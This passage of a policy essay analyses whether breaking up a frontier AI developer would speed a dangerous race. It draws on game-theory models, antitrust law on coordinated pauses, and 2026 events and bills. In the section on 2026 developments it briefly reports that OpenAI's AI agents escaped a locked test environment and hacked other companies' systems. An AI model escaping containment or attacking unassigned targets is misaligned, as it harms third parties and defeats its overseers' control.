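Gan's inputs are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The 75 percent risk for three developers is therefore an assumption, and only the other rows are results. If the risk for three racing developers is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 points, compared with 69 points in the main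 case. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three developers spend half their computing power on capability.

The value of a head start affects risk as much as the number of developers does. With three developers, the risk would be 49 percent if a head start were half as valuable, slightly below the 53 percent for two developers in the main case, and 81 percent if it were twice as valuable, the same as for four developers in the main case. A breakup that also made it easier for customers to switch between developers could therefore lower the overall risk, because making a head start less valuable could reduce risk by more than an extra developer would add.

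Higher safety spending alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. When Gan makes all three developers spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety, they raise their capability share to 75 percent. The risk falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. If only one of the three slowed to the pace of a common rule, its rivals would still spend 35 percent on capability, and the risk would fall only to 57 percent.

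### Dividing a company instead of adding one

In Gan's model, each new developer arrives with as much computing power as the others already have. A horizontal split would instead divide the computing power that one company owns.

In Gan's equation for progress, speed depends on the square root of the computing power spent on capability, so halving a developer's computers has the same effect as halving its research share. With half its computers, a developer that would have finished takeoff in 18 months would need 22.1 months. But each half of a divided developer could recover most of the lost time by taking computing power away from customers. If it raised its capability share from 50 to 95 percent, it would finish in about 18.3 months.

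The two halves' undivided rivals would still have all their computers. If those rivals also raised their share to 95 percent, they would finish in 14.6 months, well ahead of either half. The breakup would then have put other companies in the lead while making everyone hurry. Gan calculates choices only for developers of equal size, so we can't tell from the model whether four unequal developers would behave like this.

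The result also depends on what happens to the danger that each developer creates. The figures above assume that total hazard stays the same when a developer is added and everyone keeps the same research share. That might be right if the danger depends on what the industry as a whole is doing. Gan also considers a version in which each developer's hazard is fixed, so a fourth developer adds a fourth source of danger. The hurdle is then

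3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB)

This gives 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. Each developer races slightly less hard when a fourth joins, much as in Polborn's model. But if all four kept spending half their computing power on capability, the fourth developer would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 84 percent. Slower research offsets some of this increase, but the total risk still rises with each added developer in all the cases Gan calculates.

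A real split would probably fall between the two versions. The two successors would train separate frontier models, so each could make its own fatal mistake. Each would also have fewer computers, which should reduce the danger it poses.

### What a lead is worth

A breakup's effect on the lead could matter more than its effect on the number of developers. In the full-information version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety depends only on the capability gap between the top two developers (Δ) and on enmity (e), and it equals Δ/e. Suppose e is 0.5 and three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so its safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

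If a court splits the leader into two developers with capabilities of 0.7 each, the lead disappears and the formula gives no safety. If it splits the leader into 0.8 and 0.5, the lead is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. But if it splits the second developer into two of 0.3 each, the leader is 0.5 ahead of its closest rival and the formula gives complete safety. Each split raises the number of developers from three to four, so we can tell little about safety from the number alone.

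A lead gives a developer time for safety work but may not give it a reason to do any. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) first models a company with no rivals that must decide whether to release an AI immediately or test it first. If the AI is safe, the company earns a profit of 1 in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, the company pays a liability of L. Suppose tests catch 80 percent of unsafe systems and the company values both periods equally. With L = 4, the company releases without testing if the chance that the AI is unsafe is below 24 percent. With L = 1, that threshold rises to 56 percent.

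The monopolist in their model makes the best choice for society only if it bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefits. A company could never pay for most of the damage from a global catastrophe, so a dominant developer might well release too early. If the developer isn't cautious, there is no caution for a breakup to remove, so the case against splitting a leader is strongest when there is evidence that it uses its lead to work on safety.

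Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, and danger begins when the more capable firm moves ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous a permanent race would be:

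- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent safe pace from a level start.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

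When the firms can keep to a safe pace, the one behind still races, and the leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. The leader won't pause if safety research is too far behind, because it would lose too much profit while its existing models stayed dangerous. Its choice also depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, if the rival will race forever, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing immediately, so it races. If the leader expects the rival to slow down after drawing level, it pauses.

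In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two evenly matched firms can still restrain each other, because each can see the other speed up and respond. This gives more hope for a close contest than *Racing to the Precipice*, where a tie removes all safety. But Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so we can't tell from their work whether a third or fourth would end that restraint.

Models also differ on whether greater danger slows a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that higher risk favors restraint. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because fear of coming second removes most of the value of waiting. If that model is right, warnings about the danger won't protect us from the effects of a breakup.

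### Whether developers should know who is ahead

The models also differ on how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows and 42 percent if everybody does. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety. But Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can keep a new model private for months, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

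The difference comes mainly from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so information can only change that decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms interact repeatedly, so being seen can deter them from speeding up. Frontier developers release models every few weeks and watch each other closely, which fits the second model better. On that view, requiring successor companies to reveal what their private models can do would help.

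### How people behave when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. Pairs of participants played a game about developing a technology. In each round, a player who chose "Safe" moved forward one step, and a player who chose "Unsafe" moved 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, and each Unsafe choice made this more likely. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

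The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In their fullest statistical model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds were about 26 percent lower for each step the player was ahead. The second result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when they left the player's first-round choice out of the model (p = 0.113).

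The effect of falling behind also depended on what players had just done. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the combined estimates imply slightly more risk-taking as their lead grew. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risky behavior than it is for the claim in the paper's title.

The experiment is also a weak guide to AI catastrophe because the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Its design resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe developers also move faster and bear the risk themselves. Every game had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a third or fourth joins. If its main finding applies to companies, the greatest danger from a breakup would come from the most reckless successor, whose early releases other developers might copy.

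### Rivals in other countries

A U.S. court can break up an American developer but not its competitors in China, so a breakup would reduce the developer's lead over foreign rivals as well as domestic ones.

The four-month delay from halving a developer's computing power gives a rough idea of how much a breakup could shrink its lead. If a court ordered such a split and neither half spent a larger share of its computing power on capability, a dominant American developer that was a year ahead of its closest Chinese rival would keep most of its lead, but one that was only three months ahead would lose all of it. The best Chinese open-weight model is currently about three months behind, though lags on today's tests may not match lags during a future takeoff.

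In today's market, splitting one company would not cost the United States its lead, because at least one other leading American developer would remain whole. A breakup would seriously weaken that lead only if the company was far ahead of every other American developer. The national lead is therefore most likely to suffer when antitrust concern is greatest.

A smaller lead over a foreign rival could also harm safety more than a smaller lead over a domestic one. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two countries, including their relative knowledge and the enmity between them. In the formula by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but only 0.25 if enmity is 0.8. The American government would probably mind losing to China more than American developers mind losing to one another. After a breakup, officials who feared losing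 the national lead might press all American developers to hurry, including those the court had not broken up.

### When rivals slow each other down

Competition can also lead developers to wait. Choi and colleagues assume, in the two-company version of their model, that an early release shows everyone whether a product is safe. A company that waits can run its own tests and learn from its rival's experience. If the two products are similar, a failure in one suggests the other may be unsafe too, so each company would like its rival to release first.

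In the model, whether companies race or wait depends on how likely their products are to be unsafe. When that likelihood is low, competition causes companies to release too early. When it is higher, too few release early, and when it is higher still, the danger is so great that none do, with or without competition.

The successors to a divided company would have almost identical products at first, which could make racing either more or less likely. If tests are unreliable, each company can learn about its own product's safety by watching the other's release, so both have a reason to wait. If tests are reliable, they learn less from each other, and similarity makes racing more likely. When one product is safe the other probably is too, and the company that releases first keeps more of the market.

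AI tests are far from perfect, which favors waiting. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, and nobody can learn from a rival's mistake if it causes an irreversible catastrophe. Their model also covers only releases, while some of the worst dangers could arise inside a company before it releases anything. Google's four releases in seven weeks in fall 2026 give little sign that developers are waiting for each other.

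Another way to slow a race is to reduce what the winner gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues by having developers promise to give away a fixed share of any enormous profits if they win. If the winner gives half to causes that every developer values as much as its own success, losing becomes half as bad, and the same lead allows twice as much safety. Two successor companies might race less if each expected to benefit from the other's profits.

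Gan finds that sharing knowledge could go further. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, all of them would advance together, which would end the contest to get ahead. Each developer's research would also speed up everyone else's, so each would bear the full effect of its own research on the shared danger. In the three-developer example, research would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

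The benefit of sharing research shrinks if developers publish late or keep some of their findings private, because each can then gain a head start. If a court made only the two successors share their findings, they would still be racing against everyone else. Publishing worldwide would avoid this, but it would also help foreign developers, whose response Gan's model leaves out.

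## Whether more developers could still agree to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that two evenly matched developers may be able to restrain each other without a regulator. A breakup would add another company to any such understanding. One chief executive can order a whole company to slow down, but two successor companies would need an agreement between competitors, which could raise antitrust problems.

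### How the number of developers affects restraint

A textbook example from game theory shows why extra companies make restraint harder. Suppose N equal developers compete for a prize worth 1 in each round. While all of them hold back, they share the prize and each gets 1/N. A developer that speeds up takes the whole prize for one round. The others then stop holding back for good, and competition eliminates everyone's profits.

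With a discount factor of δ, 1 earned in the next round is worth δ today, so holding back forever is worth 1/N + δ/N + δ²/N + …, which adds up to (1/N)/(1 − δ). Speeding up is worth 1. Restraint therefore lasts only if

(1/N)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

To sustain an agreement to slow down, two developers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and five need 0.8. The number of rivals matters for the same reason in Castillo and Kronick's cartel model, but cartels need a higher discount factor, at least 0.67 even for two, because they still earn something after peace breaks down.

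A real split would leave developers of unequal size. In this game, a developer with a share s of the prize needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep to the agreement, so the smallest developer is the most tempted to cheat. If a court halved one of three equal developers, each half would have a sixth of the prize and would need a discount factor of at least 0.83, compared with 0.75 for four equal developers.

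Splitting a dominant developer could look less harmful by this measure. If a company with 60 percent of the prize faces two rivals with 20 percent each, those rivals already need 0.8, and splitting the leader into two companies with 30 percent each wouldn't change that. But this assumes that even a small developer could take the whole prize by speeding up, which is doubtful if it is far behind. A split would also remove a dominant developer's option to slow down without anyone's cooperation.

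The length of a round, meaning how long a cheater can stay ahead before its rivals notice and respond, also matters. Suppose a developer values a dollar next year at only 60 cents today, because it thinks someone may have won the market by then. If rivals take a year to respond, the discount factor is 0.6, which is high enough for two developers to hold back, but not three. If they take six months, it is about 0.77, which is enough for four. If they take one month, it is about 0.96, and more than twenty developers could hold back. Faster detection could easily make up for the extra developer that a split creates.

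### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that rivals always notice cheating, but a company could speed up its research in private. Suppose rivals have a chance q of noticing in each round, and the cheater keeps taking the prize until they do. The condition for restraint becomes δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N − 1 + q), which gives these minimum discount factors:

| Developers | Rivals always notice | Rivals have a 50 percent chance of noticing each round |
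|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

To keep an agreement to slow down, three developers that often miss cheating must be as patient as five that always notice it. Splitting a developer also makes checking more work. If developers inspect one another, going from three developers to four raises the number of pairs from three to six. A shared auditor would avoid most of this extra work, because each new developer would add only one more company to visit.

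The example also leaves out the shared risk of catastrophe, which could make restraint easier. Suppose each developer's expected loss from the race that follows a breakdown equals one round's whole prize. Four developers would then need a discount factor of only 0.5 instead of 0.75. The risk has this effect only if managers believe in the danger but would still go back to racing after a rival cheated.

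A more serious problem is the assumption that the competition never ends. If a developer expects its next model to settle the contest permanently, the threat of later retaliation by rivals will not restrain it, however patient it is. An understanding that worked for ordinary releases could therefore fail just before the most dangerous one.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Even developers willing to slow down might break US law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons.

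Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could be treated the same way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some agreements among its teams.

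Under the rule of reason, developers would still need a court to accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that it was too dangerous for their industry.

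Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. But even a legal pause might look too risky to a company's lawyers, because private plaintiffs can collect three times their damages if they win, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

A company that pauses alone needs no agreement, so it faces little risk under Section 1. Its head can tell two research groups to stop training a model until safety tests are complete. If a breakup put those groups in separate companies, the same arrangement between them could be an illegal restriction of output.

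The legal risk also depends on the design of the pause. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the problem has been investigated and fixed and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

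| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with an auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

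Firm commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Developers therefore can't make cheating easier to detect without increasing their legal risk.

Other forms of cooperation are easier. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for tests and common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already on the market. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law on joint research, requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause unless Congress amended it.

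Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the recent debate suggests. Miller's argument is compatible with Felstead's analysis if the work consists of tests and shared information, but it is less reassuring about a binding promise to stop.

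### What developers and the government did in 2026

An open letter in 2023 asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Three years later, the companies themselves began to ask for a way to slow down.

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight (recursive self-improvement). Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. It wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. It argued that a pause by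 one company would only change which company was in front.

Anthropic gave up nothing by making this offer unless others accepted, so it is weak evidence of how the company would behave in a real pause. The offer fits the repeated game, in which each developer is willing to hold back only while the others do. But it also shows how many companies would have to agree, and a breakup would increase that number.

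On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into other companies. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Axios reports that they said "intense competitive pressure" made it impossible for any developer to slow down alone.

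Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei had thought the 2023 letter premature but now favored slowing down because AI systems were already helping to build their successors and OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with the industry on the pace of development, and the United States to seek coordination with China.

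He also recognized the antitrust problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon added that the company saw no need to wait for an exemption. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

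On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some senators were more sympathetic and had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

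Three days after Ferguson spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for the companies' chatbots and want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

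The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer. Stan explains that they also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

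No ruling, settlement or dismissal appears to have been reported by early December. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that the companies slowed down, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models by mid-November. But even if the case fails, it could discourage developers from cooperating, because it gives their lawyers a reason to object to public offers of restraint, one of the few ways competitors can signal their intentions without meeting privately.

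On September 29, President Trump and several technology company leaders, including those of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House Accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an external auditor check them and create a board committee to study the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law.

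None of these promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". But an auditor who reports to a company's own board does not tell competitors whether that company has sped up. The Accord could still help with a later pause, because auditors who already know the companies could start checking compliance sooner.

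In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a way to control the pace of frontier development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei also argues that one company can raise standards without an agreement. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

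This kind of imitation would continue after a breakup, and a larger number of employers might even give recruits more choice. However, the evidence that it happens is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence while also encouraging them to be safer. Competition for recruits also rewards practices that recruits can see, which may not include a secret decision to delay a training run.

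### Safety measure or protection for incumbents

Supporters of an antitrust exemption see a collective-action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each fears losing ground if it slows down first, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down together. An exemption would remove that legal risk. On this view, a breakup without an exemption would be the worst combination, because it would add another developer that has to agree while leaving the legal risk in place.

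Critics see established companies trying to protect themselves. Ferguson objected that regulations would create barriers to entry and "insulate their incumbency from challenge", while the exemption would let the same companies coordinate. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request is much broader than the waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

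A slowdown by the leaders alone would be a poor way to keep competitors out, because companies a few months behind would catch up. The leaders would gain protection only if outsiders had to slow down too, or had to meet requirements that only rich companies could afford.

But the leaders could profit from a slowdown even if it didn't keep competitors out. Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, partly to stay ahead of each other. An agreement to train new models less often would save all the leaders money. This financial interest makes sincerity a poor test of whether to allow a slowdown, though it doesn't prove that their safety concerns are insincere.

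The terms of the exemption would be a better test. A narrow exemption could cover only pauses that follow a failed safety test, expire after a fixed time and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Felstead suggests amending the law on joint research to permit output limits that are demonstrably linked to risk, under a transparent and time-limited process. He opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

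One argument for breakups is that having more competitors makes it harder for companies to fix prices secretly. But it also makes it harder for them to agree on safety, and a breakup cannot easily weaken only the harmful kind of cooperation.

### How a common rule would change the problem

A statute that limited every developer's speed would remove much of the need for an agreement. Companies would not have to trust one another or negotiate terms, and Felstead points out that obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. If Congress required developers to stop when a model passed a set capability threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

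The repeated game shows why the number of developers would then matter less. Cheating raises a developer's income in one round from 1/N to 1, a gain of 1 − 1/N. If a regulator catches a cheater with probability q and imposes a penalty F, cheating doesn't pay as long as

qF ≥ 1 − 1/N

With a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 1.33 times the prize for three developers and 1.5 times for four, and twice the prize is enough for any number. A government can strengthen inspections and penalties before it orders a split, but it cannot set how patient the companies are, which is what restraint depends on without a rule. Similarly, in Gan's model, a binding limit lowers the risk with three developers to the level with one.

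Even with a rule in place, having more developers would still add some risk. A regulator would have more companies to inspect after a breakup, and each could make its own fatal mistake while obeying the rule. Fines also stop being a deterrent if a company expects to win a permanent advantage, or if paying them would bankrupt it. Inspectors would need the power to stop the most dangerous training runs, not just punish companies afterward.

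The rule would also have to be adopted. In June, Felstead thought Congress was the least likely source of help in the near term. Trump has since rejected calls for regulation, according to the Associated Press, although the Accord he signed mentions possible legislation.

An American statute would not bind developers in China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. But if the best Chinese models are only about three months behind, a rule that delayed American developers by a year would eliminate the lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. This limit would apply whether the United States had three frontier developers or four.

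## What a breakup would divide, and the case for one

The US government could break up an AI developer in two main ways. It can prove in court that the company violated antitrust law and ask a judge to divide it, or Congress can pass a statute that divides the company or lets an agency do so. The choice affects safety partly because it determines how long the company would operate under the threat of a split.

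### How a court could order a breakup

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, but being large isn't illegal. The government has to show that a company has monopoly power in a particular market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals, for example through exclusive contracts, rather than by making a better product. If the judge agrees, the court holds a second round of hearings to decide the remedy. A behavioral remedy sets rules for the company's conduct, while a structural remedy, or breakup, makes it sell or separate part of its business. For mergers and investments, the government can also use Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which requires proof only that a deal may substantially lessen competition.

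Google has recently lost two monopolization cases and kept its whole business both times. In 2024 a court ruled that its search engine was an illegal monopoly, and the Justice Department asked for the sale of its Chrome web browser. Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025. A court also found that Google had an illegal monopoly in advertising technology, but Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up that business on September 2, 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

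In the second case, the government wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange and the system that websites use to manage their ads. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, explains why Judge Brinkema refused. She thought that a sale would be too complex and that rules on Google's conduct could achieve the same result. She agreed with Google that divestiture isn't the remedy for unlawful tying, which means making customers of one product take another. The government also hadn't secured a buyer, and Brinkema thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead let competing systems connect to its own on equal terms for six years, rather than the fifteen the government had asked for.

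Critics disagree about who was at fault. Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup*, that the judges "chickened out". Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University blamed the government's lawyers for not finding engineers to challenge Google's claim that its systems were almost impossible to separate. Kshirsagar added that this claim fits badly with Google's ads promoting Gemini's skill at rewriting code. An AI developer that argued its systems were too complex to separate would face the same objection about its own product.

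These cases are slow compared with AI development. The Justice Department filed the advertising case in January 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and waited 43 months for a decision on the remedy. If the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, it fell more than 40-fold in that time. An appeal can add a year or more and overturn the order. In 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, and an appeals court threw out the order in 2001. A case filed against an AI developer today might not divide it until 2030 or later.

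The government would also struggle to win. With three companies closely matched at the frontier, it would be hard to prove that any of them has monopoly power, and the market could change enough during a lawsuit to undermine the case. In November 2025 a judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, because Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube. Google is more exposed than Anthropic or OpenAI, since courts have already found that it has two monopolies. But a remedy has to address the monopoly that the government proved, and a judge who wouldn't order the sale of Chrome to fix the search market would be very unlikely to order the sale of Google DeepMind.

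A developer that lost a monopolization case would be more likely to have to end exclusive contracts, share data or make it easier for customers to leave than to split up. None of these measures would create another frontier developer. Easier switching would make a head start less valuable, which lowers the risk in Gan's model. An order to share technical knowledge with a few rivals could raise the risk if the developer was using its lead to run tests, because the order would shorten that lead.

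Congress could act faster, because a statute needs no proof of monopoly. In 1933 it gave banks about a year to separate deposit-taking from dealing in securities. A similar deadline for AI companies would give managers less time to rush out models before the split, but also less time to divide their companies in an orderly way.

### What politicians have proposed

In October 2025 Axios asked Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, whether he thought the government should break up OpenAI. Sanders answered "I do", then said there was "a deeper issue" and listed concerns including job losses, AI companions and superintelligence. In the reported remarks, he didn't explain how to divide the company or mention racing. OpenAI replied that it was growing because people found its products useful, and that a few much richer technology companies had long shaped the field.

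Sanders's later bills take other approaches. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced by June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the public fund holding these shares to be worth $7 trillion. The bill would leave each company whole, but the fund would own half of each. If the fund could vote its shares, it would have little reason to favor one developer over another, since it would profit whichever won. Common ownership might therefore reduce racing more than a breakup would, though it would also give the government great influence over the industry and a financial interest in its growth.

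In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban AI that outperforms people in most mental tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit their plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

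The bill's penalties are more severe than a breakup. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill's text, promised the "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate the ban or the pause, which Gizmodo explains as forced closure and legal dissolution. Ganglani (2026) says in a personal blog post, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that a court could order the dissolution. None of these accounts mentions a power to divide a company because of its market share. Dissolution would punish a violation and would remove a developer instead of splitting it in two.

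Closing a developer would resemble removing a cartel leader more than dividing a company would. The closed company's researchers, customers and chips would become available to its competitors. The government could destroy the forbidden model but not what the staff had learned by building it. Unlike removing a cartel leader, however, the bill would impose a pause on every developer while the government punished one of them. Of these proposals, the bill comes closest to a common rule.

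The threat of closure might also apply to companies that have not built superintelligence. The bill bans any system that has even one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research, so the bill would already outlaw the frontier developers' work. Ganglani writes that no current AI meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. Both could be right, because the list of precursors is much broader than that definition.

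The bill has little chance of passing soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports support from several employees of leading AI companies but "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar now favors a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which would set a limit for every developer without changing any company's structure.

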